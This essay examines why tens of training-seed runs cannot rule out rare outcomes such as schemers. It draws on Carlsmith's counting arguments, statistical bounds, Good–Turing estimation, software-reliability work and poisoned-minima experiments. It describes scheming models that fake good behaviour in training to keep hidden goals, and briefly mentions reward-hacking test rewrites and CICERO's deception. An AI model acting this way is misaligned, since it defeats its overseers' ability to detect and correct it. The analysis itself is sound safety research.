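# Why a few training seeds cannot reveal rare solutions such as schemers

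## Training seeds, schemers and the counting argument

A training seed is a number that fixes the random choices made in training a neural network. Training starts by giving random values to the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it behaves. It then changes the weights in many small steps, each meant to improve performance on a batch of examples from a shuffled dataset. A pseudo-random number generator produces both the starting values and the shuffle, and the seed completely determines its output. To find out how much a result depends on luck, researchers train the same model several times with different seeds and compare the outcomes.

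Such seed studies have become evidence in a dispute within AI safety about schemers, which are AI systems that would behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later, once nobody is checking them. Some people cite runs with similar results and conclude that training reliably produces the same harmless kind of model. Others cite runs with different results and conclude that many different models, possibly including schemers, fit the same training. Both sides usually rely on a small number of runs, because each run requires training the model again.

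### What changes with the seed

A run is one complete training from one seed. Thousands of copies of the resulting model still count as one run, because they share the same weights. The recipe is everything about training that stays fixed while the seed varies: the architecture, the data, the reward, the optimiser (the procedure that computes each change to the weights) and the settings.

*Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026), a study of networks that learn to compress snapshots of a simple model of magnetism, distinguishes two seeds that many projects treat as one. The model seed sets the initial weights, and the data seed determines which examples share a batch and the order of the batches. Some kinds of training have other sources of randomness. Many image generators receive fresh random noise at every step, and in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards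 for its own attempts, chance also affects which attempts it makes.

Any one of these sources of randomness seems enough to change a run's result slightly. *The FID Lottery* (2026) retrained an image generator while varying one source at a time and measured the spread in a standard score of image quality. Varying only the noise produced 77% of the spread seen when everything varied, compared with 67% for the starting weights and 51% for the data order. The study also retrained the generator 24 times with all three fixed, which left only rounding differences from parallel hardware, and it attributes the spread to the random draws rather than the rounding. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar pattern for language models with 300 million weights. The standard deviation of the final loss (the error that training tries to reduce) was 0.0082 with both seeds varying, 0.0076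 with only the starting weights varying and 0.0072 with only the data order varying. Each figure rests on five runs, too few to rank them reliably, but their closeness suggests that either source alone produces nearly as much variation as both together.

Seed studies differ in what the seed controls, so readers have to check each one. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), the seed set both the initial weights and the data order for the image experiments, but only the initial weights for the others, an arrangement the paper describes as common.

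Models trained from different seeds can reach similar losses and still behave differently on some inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that varying the starting weights and data order left accuracy on familiar kinds of input unchanged, but shifted accuracy on unfamiliar kinds by at least 10% for a plurality of its models, and by more than 90% in the most extreme case. A whole run can also go wrong. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports broadly stable patterns across ordinary seeds and one anomalous run, of a model with 410 million weights, which it attributes to a training failure. The dispute over schemers is about behaviour on unfamiliar input, because a schemer by definition does well in training.

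### What makes a model a schemer

The usual definition of a schemer comes from *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a book-length report on whether advanced AI systems will fake good motives to get power. The report calls a model a training-gamer if it understands the process that trains it and deliberately aims for reward on the episode, the span of time over which training pushes the model to do well. A schemer is a training-gamer that does this to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs.

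To scheme, a model has to understand that it is a model in training and what training rewards, care about something beyond the end of the episode, and conclude that earning reward now is a good way to get what it wants. In the most common story, poor performance would lead the optimiser to change the model's weights, and perhaps its goals with them, so the model performs well to keep its goals intact until it can act on them.

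Much bad behaviour falls outside this definition. Carlsmith's example of a mere liar is CICERO, a system that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, which promised England support and then told Germany to exploit the promise. CICERO misled another player about a move in a game, but it was not pretending to be a well-behaved AI in order to gain power. A model that cheats because it wants the reward itself is not scheming either. A coding model that rewrites the tests its program has to pass may be dishonest and even dangerous, but its aim ends with the episode and anyone can find the altered tests. Carlsmith compares such a model with an employee who simply loves good performance reviews, whereas an instrumental training-gamer resembles one who may do the same work on an ordinary day but wants the reviews in order to get a raise and, eventually, a nicer house.

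### The strict and the hazy counting argument

Much of the case for expecting schemers, even though training rewards good behaviour, rests on counting the goals that could lead a model to score highly. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. The model might want gold coins within the episode, which is the goal the reward specifies. It might want something that always coincided with gold coins in training, such as round gold objects. Or it might want the reward itself. These goals are all fairly specific. A schemer, by contrast, could want paperclips for the rest of time, or staples, or happiness, and in each case it would collect coins diligently as a means to that goal.

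In the strict counting argument, the prediction follows directly from the number of goals that lead to high reward. Far more goals do so through scheming than by any other route, so in a sense there are more schemers than non-schemers among the models that get high reward. Other things equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith sets this argument out but does not rest his case on it. The inference works, Carlsmith points out, if training behaves like a uniform draw over individual models, and schemers differ from other models in ways that might well matter to the optimiser. His analogy is a man called Bob who is going out to eat in a district with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio is a poor guide to where he ends up. Selection can also be strong enough to swamp a very lopsided count. Suppose there were 2^100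 scheming goals for every other goal, and suppose that one step of training could halve the range of goals still in play. A hundred steps would then cancel the whole advantage, and a large training run may have more than a million. (Carlsmith made up the ratio for illustration.)

Carlsmith gives most weight to the version he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still earn high reward, so without some further story about why training would avoid them all, the possibility deserves substantial probability. The number of goals that lead to scheming still matters in this version, but it no longer determines a probability. Carlsmith notes that a model could also game training because it wants its developers to get raises, but he sees no need to take that seriously by default, since so few goals lead to that behavior. He calls the argument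 "unprincipled and informal" but says it still moves him. The argument is hard to test because Carlsmith doesn't specify how much probability is substantial.

Carlsmith puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25%, but people often quote this figure without its conditions. He assumes that the model is coherently goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat better than human-level. He also assumes that its developers used baseline methods, meaning pre-training on data without human labels, then reinforcement learning from human feedback on varied, long real-world tasks. He counts a model as scheming if it performs well "in substantial part" as a strategy for gaining power, which allows for mixed motives. He calls the number a gut estimate with no quantitative model behind it. He would lower it for training on shorter tasks, or for training that actively looks for bad goals before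 the model understands its situation, and raise it for more powerful models.

The 25% is therefore a degree of belief about one kind of advanced system. It did not come from counting schemers among finished runs, and the small networks in the seed studies above fall far short of the conditions the estimate assumes.

### Three measures that are easy to confuse

A solution to a training problem is any kind of model that does well on the training objective. The claim that schemers are "common" among these solutions can mean at least three things.

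The counting argument can mean that many distinct goals, or many distinct input-output functions, belong to the scheming kind. Carlsmith concedes that this count is loose, because the space of goals has no obvious units and seems to be infinite. "Count" therefore stands in for a measure over solutions, a rule that assigns a probability to each kind. The count depends on the choice of units. Dividing "wants gold for ever" into coins, bars and dust triples the number of schemers counted under that goal without changing any network's weights.

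It can mean that schemers make up a large share of the random weight settings that do the task well. To find this share, one would draw weights at random from the distribution used to set starting values, keep the draws that do the task well without any training, and calculate what fraction of them are schemers.

Or it can mean that training often ends in a schemer. That is a claim about the per-run probability, p, the chance that one run of a given recipe, with a fresh seed, ends in a schemer.

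Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, give the last two exact definitions for small classifiers. Let θ stand for a full set of weights and f for the function that the network computes. The probability of hitting f by a blind draw is

$$P(f)=\int \mathbb{1}[\theta \text{ computes } f]\;P_{\text{par}}(\theta)\,d\theta ,$$

where the indicator equals 1 if the weights compute f and 0 otherwise, and $P_{\text{par}}$ is the distribution of the blind draws. Keeping only the functions that fit the training data S without error, and dividing by their total probability, gives $P_B(f|S)$, which is the second measure. For the third, the optimiser comes in:

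$$P_{\text{OPT}}(f|S)=\Pr\big[\,T(\theta_0)\ \text{computes}\ f\,\big],$$

where θ_0 is a random set of starting weights and T(θ_0) is the set of weights at which training on S ends. In words: draw starting weights, train until the network makes no errors on S, and ask how often the final weights compute f. Mingard and colleagues describe this as the size of f's "basin of attraction", the set of starting points from which training flows to f. If f gives way to a whole kind of solution, such as "schemer", the same expression yields p.

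The three measures can differ greatly, as a toy example with invented numbers shows. Under some recipe, exactly 1,000 goals would earn full reward, and 990 of them lead to scheming. An experimenter draws weights at random until 10,000 of the draws earn full reward, and finds that 3,000 of those are schemers. The share is lower because the ten other goals are simpler to encode, so each takes up far more of the space of possible weights than a scheming goal does. The experimenter then trains the model from 10,000 seeds, and only 20 runs end in a schemer, because nearly every run settles on one of the simple goals before the model knows enough about its situation to game its training.

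| What one counts | Schemers | Others | Schemers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals that earn full reward | 990 | 10 | 99% |
| Random weight settings that earn full reward | 3,000 | 7,000 | 30% |
| Training runs, by where they end | 20 | 9,980 | 0.2% |

All three rows describe the same architecture and reward. The first two rows don't set an upper limit on the third. If the developers reorder the data so that the model learns about its own training before its goals settle, the third row might become 6,000 schemers in 10,000 runs while the other two stay the same.

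Repeated training runs sample only the last row. Each new seed changes the starting weights and the order of the data, and the resulting run is a single draw with probability p of producing a schemer. This involves neither listing possible goals nor searching blindly for weights that perform well. Mingard and colleagues estimated $P_{\text{OPT}}$ this way, training between ten thousand and a million networks per experiment and counting how often each function appeared. Their study was in effect a seed study, on a scale that nobody could afford with a large language model.

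A counting argument therefore has to justify the inference from the count to the outcome of training. The strict version does this by assuming a uniform draw. A more careful version would argue in two steps, from the count to the share of random weights and then from that share to the outcome of training.

There is some evidence for the second span. Mingard and colleagues approximated the blind-draw probabilities and found that $P_B$ and $P_{\text{OPT}}$ agreed closely across several architectures and optimisers, on tasks such as sorting images of digits or film reviews into two classes. The same results are evidence against the first span. In these experiments, a function is a list of yes-or-no labels for the test items, so 100 items allow 2^100 functions, and a plain count weights them equally. Yet among functions that fit the training data perfectly, the blind-draw probability can vary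 by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and a tiny, mostly simple fraction of them accounts for nearly everything that training finds. The well-known objection that counting would also predict hopeless overfitting concerns this same gap between counts and probabilities.

This agreement may not extend to schemers. The networks were small and had no meaningful goals. The comparison also covered only functions found in the trained samples, so it provides little evidence about solutions too rare to appear there, which may include schemers.

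Whether the second span holds in general depends partly on path dependence. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines this as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process and its dynamics. Carlsmith thinks the term covers several questions that may have different answers. Would the same recipe with different starting weights give an importantly different model? Would a slightly different recipe do so? Does it matter that training has to build a model step by step, whereas a blind draw could produce the finished model at once? A seed study keeps the recipe fixed, so it bears directly only on the first question. The third is, in effect, whether the second and third rows of the table can differ. Carlsmith takes the results of Mingard and colleagues as weak evidence that the steps do not matter, but he guesses that they do, and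 that scheming is more likely if so.

A laboratory that trains a model n times has n draws from the last row and none from the other two. What can it infer about p if all n models behave alike, or if they differ?

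## Why tens of clean runs leave a rare outcome open

Suppose that all n runs are clean, meaning that the laboratory finds no schemer among the resulting models. The argument that this reveals almost nothing about rare schemers is easiest to follow under two assumptions that favour the laboratory. The first is that the runs are independent and each has the same probability p of producing a schemer. The second is that the laboratory recognises every schemer it produces. Either assumption may fail in practice, since all the runs share a recipe and a schemer has reason to hide, but the argument works even if both hold.

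A single run misses the rare outcome with probability 1 − p. For n independent runs the probabilities multiply:

$$\Pr(\text{no schemer in } n \text{ runs}) = (1-p)^n .$$

With p = 1% and 50 runs, this comes to about 61%. The invented recipe described earlier gave 20 schemers in 10,000 runs, so its p was 0.2%. A laboratory that trained 50 models with it would see no schemer 90% of the time, and one that trained 1,000 would still see none 14% of the time. (These percentages, and the others below that carry no source's name, are arithmetic from simple formulas and not measurements.)

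Rare outcomes can matter a good deal. If developers trained 100 advanced models over some years, each with an independent 1% chance of being a schemer, the chance of at least one schemer would be about 63%.

### The upper bound after n clean runs

The same formula shows which values of p a clean record rules out. By convention, statisticians reject a value if it would have given the observed record less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and solving for p gives the exact 95% upper bound:

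$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

The bound can also be estimated mentally. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is close to 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen, provided the series had more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a particular complication cannot rule out a risk of about 3%.

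| Clean runs | Exact 95% upper bound on p | Rule of three | Chance of missing an outcome with p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 90% |
| 25 | 11.3% | 12% | 78% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 61% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% | practically nil |

Collections of models exist at some of these sizes. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses two public ones, a set of small image classifiers trained from 1,000 seeds and a set of 25 separately pre-trained language models. If a perfect test found no instance of some behaviour in either set, the bound would be 0.3% for the image classifiers' recipe and 11.3% for the language models'. The second collection also contains 125 fine-tuned models, five from each pre-trained one, but the study uses only one from each group of five to keep its runs independent. Treating all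 125 as separate trials would give a bound of 2.4%, which is far too low if the behaviour arises in pre-training.

After fifty clean runs, the upper bound on p is 5.8%, which is easy to misread as an estimate. Those runs are most probable if p is zero, and they do not show that p is near 5.8%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper bound as a cautious substitute for the true risk can backfire when it is used in later calculations or decisions. A laboratory would make this mistake if it trained 50 models, found no schemers, and then planned as if one model in seventeen were a schemer.

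To have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome at least once, a laboratory needs 11 runs if the outcome's probability per run, p, is 25%, 29 if p is 10%, 299 if p is 1%, and 2,995 if p is 0.1%. The number of runs needed is roughly 3/p, so an outcome ten times rarer takes about ten times as many runs to find. A seed study with tens of runs will therefore probably catch outcomes that happen at least one time in ten, but will probably miss much rarer ones.

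### Clean runs as evidence between hypotheses

The bound divides values of p into those it excludes and those it allows, which hides how much the strength of the evidence from clean runs varies between claims. Comparing how probable the observed record is under each specific hypothesis helps show this variation.

If p were 25%, the probability of thirty clean runs would be 0.75^30, or about 0.02%. If p were 1%, the probability would be 74%, and if p were 0.1%, it would be 97%. Someone who initially thought 25% and 1% equally likely should now favour 1% by about 4,100 to one. Under the two assumptions above, thirty clean runs therefore refute the claim that schemers are common for that recipe.

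They barely touch the claim that schemers are rare. Suppose somebody is evenly divided between p = 0, where training never produces a schemer, and p = 1%. The first hypothesis makes thirty clean runs certain and the second gives them a probability of 74%, so Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(p=1\%\mid 30\text{ clean runs})=\frac{0.5\times 0.74}{0.5\times 0.74+0.5\times 1}\approx 42.5\% .$$

Thirty clean training runs have lowered this person's belief in the 1% hypothesis from 50% to 42.5%. If the hypothesized rate were 0.1% instead, the same runs would have lowered that belief only to 49.2%. Lowering belief in the 1% hypothesis below 5% would take 293 clean runs.

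Thirty clean runs of one recipe would count against the view that every run of that recipe has a 25% chance of producing a schemer. Carlsmith's 25% is not a per-run probability, so he could hold it while thinking that some recipes almost always produce schemers and others almost never do.

Most people spread their belief about p over many values, and what they conclude from clean runs then depends heavily on that starting belief. One traditional way to represent ignorance is to treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean runs, the probability that the next run is a schemer is then 1/(n + 2), which is 3.1% for thirty runs. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and gives 1.6% from the same thirty runs. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that different "noninformative" priors can lead to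 conflicting conclusions when no event has occurred, and recommends stating beforehand what one actually believes and why.

That advice suits the dispute over schemers, though it won't make the parties agree. Someone who expects one schemer in 1,000 runs, as firmly as if they had seen 1,000 earlier trials, would lower their estimate from 0.100% to 0.097% after 30 clean runs. The new estimate would still depend almost entirely on whatever led them to one in 1,000, which might be a counting argument or an argument about how training works.

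### Estimating the probability of outcomes nobody has seen

So far we have classified each run only as a schemer or not. A laboratory could instead sort its models into many kinds, for example by how they behave on unfamiliar inputs. How often kinds repeat then gives some information about kinds that have not appeared yet. Few surprises probably remain if every new run resembles an earlier one, but if new kinds keep turning up, there are probably more to come.

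Good–Turing estimation makes this precise. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and, as *STADS* (2018) recounts, credited it to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma codes. The quantity it estimates is the "missing mass", the total probability of all the outcomes that have not appeared in n trials. The estimate is the share of trials whose outcome appeared exactly once:

$$\widehat{M}=\frac{\Phi_1}{n},$$

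where Φ₁ is the number of outcomes seen once.

*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) gives a way to see why this works. If we set one run aside, its outcome would be new to someone who had seen only the others exactly when no other run shared it. Repeating this check for every run gives the fraction of runs whose outcome would have been new, which is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next run's outcome will be new.

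Suppose 50 runs produce 40 models of one kind, 6 of another, 2 of a third, and 2 that each resemble no other. Two of the 50 runs therefore had outcomes that appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next run produces a new kind is 2 in 50, or 4%.

With 50 runs this figure is very uncertain. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, showed that the estimator's worst-case expected squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n when n is large. Taking the square root at n = 50 gives a typical error of about 11 percentage points. The error in the example should be smaller, because the worst case involves many equally likely kinds and the example does not. Their formula gives about 4 points for the example's counts, which is still as large as the estimate itself. They also proved that no estimator can have a worst-case squared error below about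 0.25/n, or roughly 7 points with 50 runs, so a better estimator would not help much.

For rare outcomes, the error relative to the true value matters more than the absolute error. Suppose a recipe produces one harmless kind of model 99% of the time and a schemer 1% of the time. In 61% of studies with 50 runs, all the models are harmless and the Good–Turing estimate of the probability of unseen kinds is zero. That is off by only one percentage point, but it misses the schemers completely. In another 31% of studies, exactly one schemer turns up, and the estimate is 2% although no unseen kind remains.

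Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no method, including Good–Turing, can estimate the missing mass (the total probability of unseen outcomes) to within a small relative error for every possible distribution, however many samples it receives. Their proof uses distributions in which outcomes become rarer very quickly. It constructs pairs of these distributions that have some chance of producing identical samples, although their missing masses differ in the ratio 7 to 5. An estimate depends only on the sample, so when the samples are identical it is the same for both distributions and wrong for at least one. Good–Turing does better on heavy-tailed distributions, where rare kinds are so numerous that new ones keep appearing. A training recipe that produces one dominant kind of model and one rare kind does not have a heavy tail.

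Even a perfect estimate of the missing mass would not identify the unseen outcomes, because the method uses only the number of times each kind of outcome appeared. In the example, the 4% could be schemers, models that failed to learn the task, harmless oddities, or almost any mixture of these. The estimate also depends on how finely the researcher sorts the models. Sorting by exact weights makes every run unique, so the estimated chance of something new is 100%, while sorting by whether a model passed its final exam may put all the runs in one group and reduce the estimate to zero.

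The missing mass can still serve as an upper bound on the probability of unseen schemers, because they cannot be more probable than all unseen kinds together. *STADS* uses this reasoning in software testing, where a program called a fuzzer feeds generated inputs to other software to trigger errors. If no error has appeared, the estimated chance of seeing something new limits the chance that the next input exposes a detectable error. A fuzzer can generate many inputs with little compute, so its estimate can rest on a large sample, but an upper bound estimated from 50 training runs may be several percentage points too low.

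### Seed advice made for averages

Nearly all the advice in machine learning on how many seeds to use is about comparing averages. Some of the recommended numbers are feasible for a laboratory, but applying this advice to rare outcomes gives false reassurance.

In an experiment reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), researchers trained the same algorithm ten times to make a simulated body run, changing only the seed. They split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages looked as if they came from two different algorithms, and a standard test gave a p-value of 0.0016. The paper also criticizes published work for often averaging fewer than five runs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer responded to such problems with *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a tutorial on choosing enough seeds for a statistically sound comparison of two algorithms.

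*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives current numbers. The calculation is a standard one:

$$n=\frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where n is the number of seeds for each of the two recipes, Δ is the difference in average score that one wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation between runs. The two z values express how often one is willing to see a difference that isn't there or to miss one that is; with the customary settings they are 1.96 and 0.84. The guide measured a σ of about 5 percentage points, which means that a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per recipe, a gain of 3 points takes 44 and a gain of 2 points takes about 99.

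Suppose a laboratory follows this advice and one of its recipes produces a schemer 1% of the time. Training with 16 seeds would produce no schemers 85% of the time, and training with 99 seeds would produce none 37% of the time.

Ruling out a rare outcome takes more runs than estimating an average. Every run has a score, so every run helps to estimate the average, but a run that ends in an ordinary model shows only that the rare outcome did not happen that time. A schemer would also hardly change the average, because it performs well in training by definition. Even if it scored 50 points below the other models on some test, at p = 1% it would lower the recipe's average by only half a point, a quarter of the smallest gain in the guide's calculation.

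The standard deviation of 50 honest models' scores doesn't help us estimate how often training produces a model with other aims. It can help us estimate how often extreme scores occur if the distribution of scores has a known shape, such as a bell curve. But a schemer differs from other models in what it is trying to do, and it need not have an extreme score.

Even for averages, no single seed count suits every purpose. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) used speech models trained from six seeds to measure how unequally they served different groups of speakers. It estimated that 1 to 94 seeds are needed, depending on the measure and the difference to be detected, and describes these figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude. They would be hard to apply to another measure of fairness, let alone to the frequency of a rare kind of model.

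Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, sorted 85 language-processing papers by how they used random seeds. Some picked the best of several models, some combined models trained from different seeds, and some measured how sensitive a method is to the seed. Others used a single fixed seed or compared the performance of different methods, and Bethard considers both risky. None of his categories covers estimating how often a recipe yields a rare kind of model, so it is unsurprising that the field's rules of thumb don't help with it.

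### The precedent in software reliability

Engineers faced a similar problem when aircraft and nuclear plants began to rely on computers for critical functions. The software had to fail extremely rarely, and the obvious way to show this was to run it for a long time and see whether it failed.

The main example in Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) is a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. They pointed out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

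They then worked out what perfect performance in testing can show. Suppose that software has run for t₀ hours without failing, and that the observer has no prior opinion about its failure rate. Under their model of ignorance, the probability that it survives another t hours is

$$R(t)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a period without failure supports only even odds of another equally long period without failure. The engineers would have to observe a billion hours without failure, more than 114,000 years, to reach even odds of another billion. Almost the same rule applies to training runs. If every value of p is equally likely beforehand, 30 clean runs give even odds that the next 31 will all be clean.

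Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but Littlewood and Strigini found that nearly all of the confidence must then come from that knowledge. In one of their examples, software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the target is an even chance that it will survive a million hours. To reach that target, an observer in the example must have given the software a 46% chance of surviving that long before the test, which then added only four percentage points.

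Littlewood and Strigini also considered a case very close to a seed study, in which a company has used a development method n times and every product has met its reliability target. The method corresponds to the recipe and each product to a run. If the projects are independent and nothing is known in advance about the method's success rate, the probability that the next product also meets its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). They concluded that, with the usual small values of n, there is still a significant chance that the next product falls short.

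Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), reached a similar conclusion at NASA. They started from the formula above, in the form 1 − (1 − p)^n for the chance of at least one failure in n inputs. They argued that ordinary testing would take too long to confirm "ultrareliability", which they defined as a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a system has a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, engineers testing ten copies at once should expect to wait 114,155 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait is still 114 years, and a single failure would be too little for a firm estimate.

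Butler and Finelli's warning about extrapolation also applies to seed studies. Some engineers hoped to avoid the problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will almost never fail together. Butler and Finelli asked what would happen if joint failures occurred at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The engineers could test for a hundred years and most likely see none. They might then conclude that the failures were independent and estimate a failure rate hundreds of times lower than the true one. A laboratory that sees no schemers in fifty runs and concludes that its recipe doesn't produce them makes a similar mistake, because the rate could be too low for fifty runs to detect without being zero.

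Seed studies need far fewer trials than software engineers do, because nobody in the dispute over schemers is asking for proof that p is below 10⁻⁹. Confirming that p is below 1% takes hundreds of trials rather than billions. But each trial is harder to run, because it requires a complete training run of a large model. Software tests can be much quicker. Butler and Finelli found that testing becomes feasible for a system that receives few inputs in service but can process test inputs quickly. In their most favourable example, a system with one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test lasted 16 days.

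### Whether any number of runs would be enough

However many clean runs a laboratory produces, some value of p is small enough to make them unsurprising. A pessimist can always claim that p is that small, so this reasoning may seem to justify worrying forever.

The objection is fair against anyone who demands proof that p is exactly zero, since no finite number of runs could provide it. It fails against anyone who says what level of p would be tolerable. If a laboratory wants confidence c that p is below the tolerable level, it needs

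$$n=\frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

clean runs, rounded up.

| Tolerable p | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Many readers misunderstood Littlewood and Strigini in a similar way. The two had shown how much failure-free operation a given claim needs at a given level of confidence, and had left readers to judge whether that much testing was feasible. In 2011, they noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that these readers had mistakenly credited them with a fixed limit on what anyone could demonstrate, often a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. They added that faster computers had since made much longer tests possible, and that other doubts had then become more important, such as whether the test could be trusted to recognise a failure.

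The tolerable level can't be worked out from statistics alone, because it depends on how much harm one schemer could do and how many models developers will train. People will disagree about both, but naming a level makes it easier to see where they disagree. Thirty clean runs give 96% confidence that p is below 10%, which is enough if 10% is tolerable, but only 26% confidence that p is below 1%.

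## The case that repeated good outcomes count against schemers

People who argue from good outcomes usually have a much longer record in mind than thirty clean runs, which are weak evidence about rare schemers. Neural networks trained by ordinary methods nearly always apply what they have learned to new data, and anyone who had tried to predict this by counting possible networks would have expected the opposite. AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope based their case on this fact in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, published on the blog AI Optimists in 2024. Alex Turner, who had written two papers based on counting arguments, made a similar case after reading a draft of their post.

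Turner made the narrower claim that counting arguments give practically no evidence that pre-training followed by light reinforcement learning from human feedback will produce a schemer. He left aside systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents, and he did not claim that making AI safe would be easy.

### Counting functions predicts overfitting

A network overfits when it does well on its training data but badly on new data of the same kind. Belrose and Pope apply Carlsmith's strict counting argument to overfitted networks instead of schemers. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, whereas an overfitted one can do almost anything on inputs outside its training data. By this reasoning, there are "more" overfitted networks, so other things equal, training should produce one.

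Their worked example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers, from a 2022 experiment by Caballero and colleagues. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. If a function may assign any sum to any pair, the number of functions is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}\approx 1.10\times 10^{430{,}100{,}828}.$$

The training set contained 992 problems. A function that gets all of them right is still free to give any answer to the other 99,999,008, which leaves

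$$19{,}999^{99{,}999{,}008}\approx 2.75\times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$$

functions with a perfect training score. One picked at random from these would answer only about 5,000 of the nearly 100 million unseen problems correctly. Belrose and Pope report that the share of functions scoring above 50% on new problems was too small for their software to compute. (A rough calculation with logarithms puts it near one in 10^185,000,000.) Yet the network in the experiment did generalise to new problems.

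The counting argument also implies that larger networks generalise worse, since they can represent more bad functions. According to Belrose and Pope, wider networks usually generalise better and never worse, provided the training settings are scaled properly with width.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome unless there is a reason to favour some. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. It works for the six faces of a die, but if one applies it to all the angles at which a die could come to rest, it implies that dice will often balance on a corner. They think the hazy counting argument has the same flaw, because there are also "lots of ways" to overfit and still score well in training.

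The parallel would fail if networks could not compute the bad functions, which is a real possibility in the addition example. Specifying one of those functions takes about 179 megabytes, which is more than 40 million 32-bit weights can hold, so a network that size or smaller could not represent most of them. Belrose and Pope therefore need evidence that real networks can fit their training data and still fail everywhere else.

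### The minefield of bad minima

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, produced such networks on purpose. They added a "poison" term to the training loss:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1-\beta}{|D_t|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_t}-\log p_\theta(x,y)\;+\;\frac{\beta}{|D_p|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}-\log\big[1-p_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

Here p_θ(x, y) is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to label y for input x, D_t is the training set, and D_p is a set of further examples from the same source, called poisoned examples. The first sum shrinks as the network gets the training examples right, and the second shrinks as it gets the poisoned examples wrong. The factor β sets the share of poisoned examples in each batch. A network with enough weights can drive both sums to nearly zero.

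The best-known result comes from a toy task called the swiss roll, in which a network learns to separate two classes of points that coil around each other. Huang and colleagues trained a network on it in the ordinary way and saved its weights after every ten passes through the data. They then started poisoned training from each set of saved weights. All the poisoned networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on test data, where guessing gives 50%. The ordinary network fitted the training data perfectly and scored 98.5% on the test data. In their figure caption, Huang and colleagues describe the bad solutions as a "minefield" that ordinary training finds its way through.

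Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs of house numbers. Two networks with the same architecture, settings and starting weights both reached 100% accuracy in training, but the ordinary one scored 97.1% on test data and the poisoned one 28.2%. Their explanation is that good solutions occupy far larger regions of weight space, so a search is far more likely to end in one. They also trained an image classifier with 13 different optimisation methods, two of which used no gradients, and every method produced a network that generalised well. They concluded that the choice of optimiser could not be the main reason networks generalise well.

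The experiment shows that bad solutions exist, that a modified loss can reach them easily, and that some lie close to the path of ordinary training. They are close partly because each poisoned run began on that path. The experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary training avoids the bad solutions. The figure shows a single ordinary run, and the volume measurements use ten runs for the swiss roll and four for the house numbers. Ten good runs alone would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26%. Confidence that ordinary training avoids the bad solutions comes from the experience of the whole field.

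That experience also depends on ordinary training recipes. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained image classifiers on random labels first and then on the correct ones, with no poison term in the loss. One network reached 100% training accuracy but 56.0% test accuracy, compared with 84.8% test accuracy when trained from ordinary random weights. The reported spread across five seeds was below one percentage point in both cases. When they also penalised large weights and added altered copies of the images, the two test accuracies rose to 94.2% and 94.7%.

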